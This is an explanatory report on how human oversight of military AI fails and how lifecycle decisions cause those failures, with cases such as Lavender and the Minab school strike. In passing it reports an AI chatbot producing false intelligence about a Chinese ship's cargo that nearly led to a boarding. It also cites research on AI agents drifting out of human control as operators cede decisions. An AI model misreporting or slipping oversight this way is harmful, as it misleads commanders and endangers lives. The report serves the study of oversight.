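# Human oversight failures in defence AI and their origins in lifecycle decisions

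## What human oversight of defence AI means and where in the lifecycle it is decided

Human oversight of a defence AI system is a person's ability to monitor the system, notice when it is wrong, and correct or stop it in time. The person who does this, the overseer, might be an analyst who checks proposed targets or an officer who watches an air defence display. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (Conn and Bode, 2025) describes a human role of this kind as a principle common to the international initiatives on military AI. Agreement on the principle does not settle what the overseer must be able to do or who is responsible for making sure they can do it.

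A defence AI system's lifecycle runs from the first idea through design, development, testing and use to retirement. People make upstream decisions before anyone uses the system, and these decisions largely determine what overseers can later know or do. For example, by the time an overseer starts work, other people have chosen what the screen shows, how fast recommendations arrive and what the stop command stops.

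### The systems and the people beside them

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for the people who make decisions. Israel's Habsora is an example. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, by the European think tank cep, cites investigative reporting that Habsora recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of junior operatives, in real time and in greater numbers than human analysts could.

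Command-and-control software gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield and a way to direct forces from it. The US military's main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines separate military systems and intelligence sources in one interface and speeds up finding and striking targets (DefenseScoop, 2026). Every US combatant command, or regional theatre, already uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's own claim about growth. Maven's users can also check labels that other AI tools have assigned, so the categories of command and decision support overlap in one product.

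Conn and Bode use the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, come close to meeting this definition. Operators usually approve each strike, but Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some that apply force without human approval in the last stage of flight.

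A person is *in the loop* when the system needs that person's approval for each action. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* adds a third label, "off the loop", for systems that leave people out altogether. The labels describe how a system is operated more than the system itself. Conn and Bode note that at least 89 militaries have air defence systems, which typically offer several modes. In automatic mode, these systems detect targets and fire on them within pre-programmed limits, with no further human input. Switching modes can therefore move the same crew from in the loop to on the loop.

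### Why approval is not the same as oversight

Being in the loop can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Nothing happens until somebody agrees, but an approval only records that agreement. Suppose a system sends an analyst forty proposed targets an hour and a proper check of one takes ten minutes, so the analyst can check six an hour. If the unit expects an answer on all forty, the analyst will approve the other thirty-four without judging them.

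In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, a statement to a UN meeting in Geneva, political scientist Ingvild Bode (2026) describes nominal human control, in which people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform them. Decision-support systems are her main example because the operator formally has the final say over every target. She connects the problem with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag.

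Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The practitioners and researchers consulted for Nadibaidze's *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025) want people to keep more than a veto or nominal approval when AI is used. Speed widens the gap between responsibility and the means to prevent harm, a concern Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* from a September hearing in Washington, held after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

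Newer systems may weaken human approval in a less visible way. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) examines AI agents built on large language models, which pursue goals with some initiative. Armed forces are considering these agents for intelligence analysis and for data fusion, which merges many sources into one account. An agent used this way interprets the evidence before a person sees it. The commander may still approve the strike, but on the basis of an account that no human put together. The paper concludes that some of these agents are unfit for any part of the process that leads to lethal force, though it allows that others may remain compatible with human control.

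Human checking can still be useful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research and found mixed results. People often miss the errors of automated systems and sometimes overrule correct outputs, but operators have also caught the machine's mistakes in documented cases. The circumstances in which a programme's overseers will work therefore matter.

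### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions for a person to reduce risk reliably. Each is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, illustrates these conditions with a scenario. Attackers have been driving cars full of explosives, disguised as civilian traffic, at the gate of a military base in a city. The guards have very little time to react, so the base commander installs remotely activated, rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. Once a guard gives the order, the guns can fire automatically inside a zone the commander has marked out. There is too little space to keep the base's own personnel entirely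 out of that zone.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The guard has it if a cease-fire command halts the guns before they hit a bystander. If the command arrives after the burst has ended, the guard has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to influence the outcome. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

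**Epistemic access** means that the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The guard has to know what the guns are doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but a guard who sees only a box around a fast-moving car cannot tell a bomber from a frightened driver, however good the controls are.

**Self-control** is the capacity to choose a course of action and carry it through. The guard can lose it when faced with fear and a deadline of a few seconds. Boredom can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that an ordinary person's mind wanders.

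**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A guard who cares about stopping cars but not about bystanders lacks fitting intentions, even with perfect equipment. Designers have limited influence over this, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that motivating work can make good intentions more likely.

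The group considers the first three conditions to be also the conditions for holding a person morally responsible, and so summarises effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In a defence programme, this means that an overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control cannot prevent the harm and is also the wrong person to blame for it.

This is a philosophical analysis, and Sterz and colleagues present it as one workable account among several. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. This finding is about how people felt and does not show that they would have caught fewer errors. Still, it suggests that the conditions depend on each other, and that a programme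 that removes an overseer's options may also weaken their grasp of the situation.

### Meaningful human control

Debates on autonomous weapons more often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which broadly means that people, not AI, must remain in control of military operations and morally responsible for them. Heijnen and colleagues draw on a well-known philosophical account by Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, who set two necessary conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it. *Tracing* requires any outcome to be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

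States have not agreed on a definition of human oversight. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* compares the official wordings. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons asked for further clarification of the type and degree of human involvement. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify which levels are appropriate, but it requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment.

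Meaningful human control is a wider idea than oversight, and a system can satisfy part of it while its overseers fail. For example, an outcome may be traceable to the officer who approved it even though that officer had no way of seeing the mistake. In the base scenario, the outcome also traces to others besides the guard. The military organisation chose to use such guns, and the commander authorised them and drew the zone. The guard decides only whether a particular car is hostile and whether to give the order. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) concludes that control should be designed into the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines.

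Some philosophers reject the view that high-stakes uses of autonomous and AI-enabled systems are permissible only under meaningful human control. Wood (2025) disputes it in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, using weapons that operate off the loop as his test case. His argument concerns what armed forces may permissibly use, so a force that has promised human oversight must still provide it, whether or not he is right.

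### Four stages and a choice in each

Several models of the lifecycle exist, including a nine-stage framework from the standards body IEEE SA. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, reduce the nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. They apply their model to a hypothetical command-and-control system, in which a commander directs crewed and uncrewed vehicles while AI tools find possible threats, track them and propose responses.

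At the planning stage, the organisation defines what the system is for, what it may not do and what role the commander has. This includes deciding what the system does when the commander doesn't answer. In Assaad and Hepworth's example, it takes no further action. A planning team could instead let the system proceed unless somebody objects within a set time. Silence would then count as consent, even if the commander was overloaded or had lost the radio link. A better display might help the commander answer sooner, but it would not change that rule.

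**Design.** Engineers turn the plan into requirements, architecture and interfaces. In doing so, they decide which information accompanies a recommendation. If the architecture passes on only a location and the label "hostile", the overseer cannot find out which sensor or record produced the label, or how old it is. Adding this information later may mean rebuilding the links between components. AutoPractices' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that 49 experts from several professions helped to write, calls for interfaces that let users identify errors and see when a system is not performing as expected.

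**Develop.** The team builds the system, then verifies that it meets its specification and validates that it meets its users' needs. The choice that matters for overseers is whether these tests include people. Assaad and Hepworth want the commander and operators in the trials because they are a critical part of the system. They also warn that a platform that works alone can fail once the team connects it to others. If a programme tests only the software, the team will learn how often the software is wrong but not how often a tired operator notices, and will have to guess how many operators the system needs.

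**Deploy.** The force brings the system into operations, maintains it and decides, among much else, how long to train its users. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the U.S. Army describes plans for a standardised eight-hour course for Maven operators. The official in charge of the training plan attributes the hurry to how quickly units are receiving the software. Eight hours may well be enough to learn the controls, but operators will practise spotting wrong outputs only if the course includes it. The AutoPractices experts recommend continuous training in that skill.

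### The two meanings of "lifecycle"

People who agree that oversight belongs "across the lifecycle" may still mean different things. Dorsey, Assaad and two colleagues report in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that they noticed this in June 2026 while preparing a joint event for a UN meeting. They work in law, engineering, political theory and international relations.

Engineers see the lifecycle as a sequence of stages that brings a system into operation and eventually retires it. Activities may repeat, but the sequence moves forward. This view is useful because it shows where a given test, review or requirement belongs.

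Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often use "lifecycle" to mean a continuing interaction between technology, institutions and people, with no fixed order. On this view, a system's risks come largely from how engineers, commanders, procurement officials, legal advisers and others deal with the technology and with one another. For example, if a software update makes a targeting tool more accurate, an engineer can record it as maintenance during deployment. But the update may also lead operators to check less and commanders to ask for more targets per day, effects that don't fit naturally into a list of stages.

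Dorsey and colleagues want to keep both meanings. They acknowledge that engineering practice already includes ways of governing a system throughout its life, and argue that human control and judgment need the same continuous attention from the planning stage on, including when deciding whether to use a system at all. They also see a risk that lifecycle language will become a checklist that names the stages without really constraining harmful uses. Their main remedy is to document how each decision connects to later ones and to make sure reports from the field reach the designers.

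### The claim that failures begin early

Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) identify twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across the stages in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*. By human agency they mean the capacity to understand a system, decide in time and act with effect, which is roughly what the four conditions describe. They argue that organisations have to build it in from before development through to the review after use, rather than relying only on the final steps of a targeting decision.

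The AutoPractices toolkit, from an overlapping team, gives examples of such concerns. In research and development, teams may leave biases in the training data unrecorded. Testers may trust a vendor's claims too much. Political leaders may overestimate the technology or overlook the risk of escalation, and during operations a unit may use a system in surroundings that nobody anticipated. The toolkit lists eleven practices for the stage before development, more than for any other. One contributor warned that if people do not exercise agency early, "at the use stage, it might be too late".

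These are expert judgments, and a long list of early practices does not show that most failures start early. The sources also share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts would be. Bode is an author of the 2025 study, the toolkit, the article with Conn and the June 2026 piece on the two meanings, and Assaad, Hepworth and Dorsey all contributed to the toolkit.

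They nonetheless make a testable claim, that upstream decisions made many of the failures at the point of use likely. Every failure has earlier decisions behind it, so a case confirms the claim only if one of those decisions deprived overseers of something they needed, such as time, information or a working way to intervene. The people who made that decision must also have had another option that was likely to leave the overseers better placed. A case counts against the claim if the overseers had everything they needed and still let the error through, or if a commander knowingly took a sound system outside its operating envelope, the conditions and uses for which its makers designed and tested it.

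## How to recognise an oversight failure in use

An approval in a log does not show whether the human control behind it was real or nominal. To find out, an investigator can look for six kinds of failure. The signs given for each are leads to follow up, because most can have innocent explanations.

### Six failures and their signs

The approval log is the first place to look for signs that overseers had too little time. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the log contains a run of approvals eight seconds apart, nobody did that check at that screen, though a colleague may have done it earlier. Approval times that shrink as the queue grows are a stronger sign. In interviews, it helps to ask overseers what they would have looked at with five more minutes. A ready answer suggests that they knew the check was incomplete.

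Armed forces want these systems partly for their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and adds that an Army corps using Maven did the work with 20 people that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. Neither comparison measures how long anyone had to check a target.

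**Missing or unverifiable information.** Overseers who lack information or cannot verify it can repeat the system's label but cannot say which source it came from or how old that source is. Logs may show that they never opened the underlying evidence, sometimes because the screen had no link to it. Omissions are harder to find. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the recommended one, from cases in which the other options never reach the commander. An approval log does not show options that the software filtered out, so an investigator has to compare what the system held with what it displayed.

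**No practical way to stop the action.** Reviewers can compare the timestamp of each stop command with that of the effect it was meant to prevent. If stop commands regularly arrive too late, the control does not work in practice. A log with no stop commands is ambiguous, because perhaps nothing needed stopping. An unannounced drill can show whether overseers are able to stop the action. Overseers have no practical means of intervening if they ask a colleague whether they are allowed to press the stop button, or telephone someone instead because the button has failed before.

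The typical sign of **excessive trust** is that an overseer approves a wrong recommendation despite having contrary evidence on the screen and time to read it. Another sign is that the overseer finds only the problems the software has flagged. Approval times that stay the same whether the evidence is weak or strong also suggest that the overseer isn't weighing it.

**Excessive distrust** shows when overseers override recommendations that later prove correct, silence alerts or redo the machine's work by hand. A high rejection rate can make this look like diligence. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, count the USS Vincennes among such cases, because its crew rejected a correct identification before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

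**Pressure not to object** is partly visible in the software. If a rejection requires a written justification and an approval takes one click, objecting takes more effort than agreeing. Rejections may also drop after a commander complains about delays, or come only from one or two stubborn people. In confidential interviews, overseers may describe doubts that they never recorded. A War on the Rocks commentary attributes this pressure to the institution, arguing that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or as friction. There is much less experimental work on this failure than on trust.

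Different failures can produce the same log entry. An overseer may approve a recommendation in eight seconds because they are rushed, the screen tells them too little, they trust the machine too much or they fear the commander. Exercises that change one condition at a time can help to separate these causes. If overseers catch an error when given ten minutes instead of one, they needed more time. If they still approve it with the contrary evidence in front of them, trust or pressure is the more likely cause. The remedy depends on the cause; for example, more training in critical thinking will not help an analyst whose queue is too long.

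### How automation bias works

Automation bias can begin as a reasonable habit. When a system is right nearly every time and checking it takes effort, overseers learn that checks rarely find an error, so they check less. Eventually the output becomes what psychologists call a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". When an error does occur, overseers don't look for evidence of it, even though that evidence may be one click away.

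Researchers call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and missing what the system did not flag an error of omission.

A more accurate system can make the habit stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software may still be worth having. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its overseers catch half of those errors, while another is wrong in 10 of 1,000 and its overseers catch none. The first lets through 50 errors and the second 10. But the second system's overseers add no protection, so a programme that counts them as a safeguard is mistaken.

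Uncritical review can also develop after a system enters service. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security and intelligence. They report that as AI agents prove useful, operators review their outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The paper is about AI that escapes human control, not targeting, but its advice to monitor how people respond to the system applies to both. A steady fall in review time after months of good service is a reason to investigate, even if nothing has gone wrong.

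### What the experiments found

Research on automation bias long focused on aviation and used small, mostly American samples. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft with some features hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

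In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often the advice misled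 them.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets did better, but even they sometimes gave up a correct answer for a wrong one with the evidence in view.

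Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI tools familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. The 236 were also volunteers from a group of 529.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. The finding implies that well-trained officers may trust a product too much if its supplier overstates its testing.

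The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the trials it counted and civilians in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The count also seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who therefore had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, which is close to the 516 the study counts.

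Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when that advice deserves trust. This was especially so when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explaining the system's output reduced the aversion.

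In a 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a researcher argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias occurs in targeting. In an experiment the researcher worked on with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system.

This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers defer to machines, but it doesn't settle the matter, because willingness to approve a recommendation doesn't show whether the decision is correct. An officer who hesitates over a machine's recommendation may be rejecting a good one or catching a bad one. Similarly, explanations that reduce distrust may also make people accept errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust,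 and that designs that prompt people to verify the output themselves work better.

### What the laboratory leaves out

These percentages don't estimate how many wrong strikes officers would approve in a war. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and a fielded system should be wrong far less often. Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias when systems were consistently accurate, so in this respect the experiments may make overseers look more alert than they would be in service.

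The order of events was also favourable, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst working through a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one. The task could not detect errors of omission either, because participants had no chance to correct anything the adviser left unmentioned.

The cadets' survey also left out working conditions that can affect oversight. It took a median of 12 minutes, too short for vigilance to decline as it might over months of reliable service from a system. The cadets worked alone, without a commander waiting for an answer or a daily number of targets to reach. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The result would be just as bad, but the cause would be a decision higher up rather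 than the operator's psychology. Horowitz and Kahn mention a similar organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003.

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. In real use, an officer might check more carefully for fear of killing the wrong person, or accept the machine's answer more readily for fear of an incoming attack. The Israeli participants were cautious when the hypothetical collateral damage was high, but this doesn't show how they would treat the hundredth target of a night shift.

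### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the best-known account of rubber-stamping in war, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It concerned Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups. According to the summary of this report in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The magazine reported that an approval took about 20 seconds.

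At 20 seconds per person, one officer could approve 180 people in an hour of continuous work. If the error rate was 10%, about 18 of them would be wrongly marked. It is hard to see how anyone could find them by examining each intelligence file so briefly.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

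In a brief footnote that relies on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues also call the early accounts of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect" and attribute the outcome to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. They place the controversy outside the scope of their study.

These explanations point to different causes. If officers had only 20 seconds, the failure was a lack of time. If commanders had decided how much uncertainty was acceptable, even a diligent officer could have followed the rules and approved people whom the system had wrongly marked. In that case, the main cause was the earlier decision about the threshold. Both explanations could be true. Approval timestamps, the threshold in force and a record of the evidence that officers opened would help to decide between them, but the public accounts consist mainly of testimony and denials.

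### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had almost acted on an AI chatbot's mistake (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

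The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes how an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer, based on classified and open sources, wrongly identified nuclear components in the cargo. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to format the material as a standard report and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as accurate. Boarding teams were preparing and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that its contents came from AI and called off the operation.

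Some details remain unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at special operations command with the discovery, while other outlets mention only officials. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

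Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst may have shown that bias, but the public accounts don't establish whether the chatbot gave sources the analyst could have checked. If it gave none, the analyst also lacked verifiable information. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

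The commanders had a different problem because the report looked like any other, and they had no reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot. Telling them to be more sceptical of AI would have achieved little, because they did not know they were relying on it. A record of the claim's origin, attached to the report, would have given them a reason to question it.

Someone caught the error because preparing to board a ship takes hours, which left time to reread the report. A report on a target in a fast-moving queue might not get a second reading. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification.

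### What a rejection rate can prove

Programme staff may cite the number of recommendations that overseers have rejected as evidence that oversight is more than a formality. This number is useful only alongside the number of recommendations that were wrong.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers reject 10. Even if all 10 rejected recommendations were wrong, 90 errors got through. If 4 of the 10 were actually right, 94 errors got through. In general, when *E* recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject a smaller number, *R*, at least *E* − *R* errors get through.

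In the best case, then, the reviewers caught 10% of the errors. They approved 990 recommendations, of which at least 90 (9.1%) were wrong, compared with 10% without any review. The human check barely changed the risk, although the programme can truthfully report that people examined every recommendation and rejected some.

The calculation works only because the number of errors is known. With the same 10 rejections and a different number of errors, the conclusion changes completely:

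| Wrong recommendations out of 1,000 | Fewest errors that passed | Largest share reviewers can have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 10% |
| 200 | 190 | 5% |

A 1% rejection rate could result from perfect oversight of a very good system or almost useless oversight of a poor one. A high rate is no better evidence of good oversight, because reviewers who reject 100 recommendations may have rejected 100 sound ones and let every error through. Setting a minimum rejection rate would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

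To interpret the rate, a programme needs an independent estimate of the errors. It can plant known mistakes in a test, or have a second team re-check a random sample of approvals afterwards. If the second team finds 9 errors in a sample of 100, the true rate among approvals probably lies between 4% and 16%. If it finds none, as many as 3% of all approvals could still be wrong, or about 30 of the 990. The second team also needs sources that the first reviewers did not use, because if both teams consult the same outdated record, they will approve the same wrong target.

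## Tracing the Minab school strike back to earlier decisions

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab as parents were hurrying to take their children home. The building was on a US target list, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). US procedure requires people to vet and approve every target, and one of the newspaper's sources said this one had been approved. If so, the question is what the people who approved it could have known.

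Counts of the dead differ. In March, the Post reported at least 175, citing Iranian state media. The same media later put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) put the number at more than 150 in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth.

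### What is established and what rests on unnamed officials

Satellite images, which outsiders can check, show that the school was once part of an Iranian naval base. The Post found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the conflict known to have Tomahawks.

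What happened inside the US military is much less certain. A US official said in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal inquiry. In May the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said the inquiry was "coming to an end". The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released any findings. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, describe the pressure from Congress that month. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). President Trump has said that old intelligence may have played a part, but also that nobody would ever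 be able to say what happened.

Most of the detail about databases, warnings and deadlines therefore comes from anonymous sources. Some of it also looks better supported than it is. Several outlets reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence, but they were relaying one CNN report of 7 July, which relied on three sources.

### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an accident theory called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She observed that accidents also happen when every part works as its designers intended, whereas older theories look for a chain of broken parts, in which one failure causes the next. In STAMP, an accident means that no person or other part of the system adequately enforced a safety limit. At Minab, the limit was that US forces must not strike a school.

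In this theory, a controller is any person or organisation with power over the system. A controller gives orders, receives feedback about their effects and holds a belief about the current situation, which Leveson calls a process model. When that belief is wrong, even a competent and well-meaning controller can give a disastrous order. A commander who wrongly believes that a building is a naval facility may approve a strike on it while following every rule.

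CAST, or Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is the accident-investigation method that goes with the theory. (STPA applies the same theory before an accident, while people can still change the design.) Reduced to its essentials, CAST has four steps:

1. Draw who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets.
2. Find out what each controller believed when they acted.
3. Ask why that belief and that action made sense to them.
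4. Move up one level, to whoever set the conditions, and repeat.

The second step normally requires interviews. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources say that Central Command has "locked down" the results and lets only a handful of officers see them. The sketch below therefore relies on press accounts. It illustrates the method, and the official report could overturn parts of it.

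The links can be classified by the kind of decision that created them. Design decisions determine how tools and procedures fit together, data decisions determine what the records contain, and staffing decisions determine how many people do the work and what skills they have. Operational decisions are those that commanders and their superiors make while preparing or fighting a campaign.

### Who controlled what

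According to the Post, US targeting relies on a database of thousands of potential targets maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Each target has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. Analysts at the DIA and on Central Command's intelligence staff supply the information. Above the analysts, officers nominate targets, legal advisers review the nominations, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves them. Sensitive targets can go to a higher level for approval. At the top, the Pentagon's leaders decide how many analysts there are and how soon the target lists are due.

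Drawing the diagram shows that it is unclear who was responsible for updating the Minab entry. A person familiar with the process told the Post that it was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. The two organisations may have known which of them it was, but an investigator would want to see the name on the entry, because a record that two organisations each expect the other to maintain is likely to go stale.

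### The final approval

The approval was an operational decision, and the public still does not know who made it or exactly what that person believed the building was. One of the Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts describe a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Any of these would have made the building look like a military objective.

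The reviewers below the commander would have had little reason to object. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people would have looked over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared current satellite images with older ones, they could hardly have noticed anything wrong. Similarly, a legal adviser who reads that a building is a naval facility can judge whether attacking a naval facility is lawful, but that judgment is worthless if the building is a school.

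Target vetting, a procedure in US doctrine that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, might have exposed the error. It is optional, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the Iranian targets. Making vetting optional was a design decision that left the check to commanders' discretion when they were busiest.

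### The warnings and the rush

According to CNN's sources, the databases contained warnings, and senior commanders saw that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date but proceeded without a fresh check, for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places these alerts inside the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If the account is right, bypassing them was an **operational decision**, and the most damaging one in the sequence for the people who made it, because they knew that nobody had recently confirmed what the building was, even though they didn't know it was a school.

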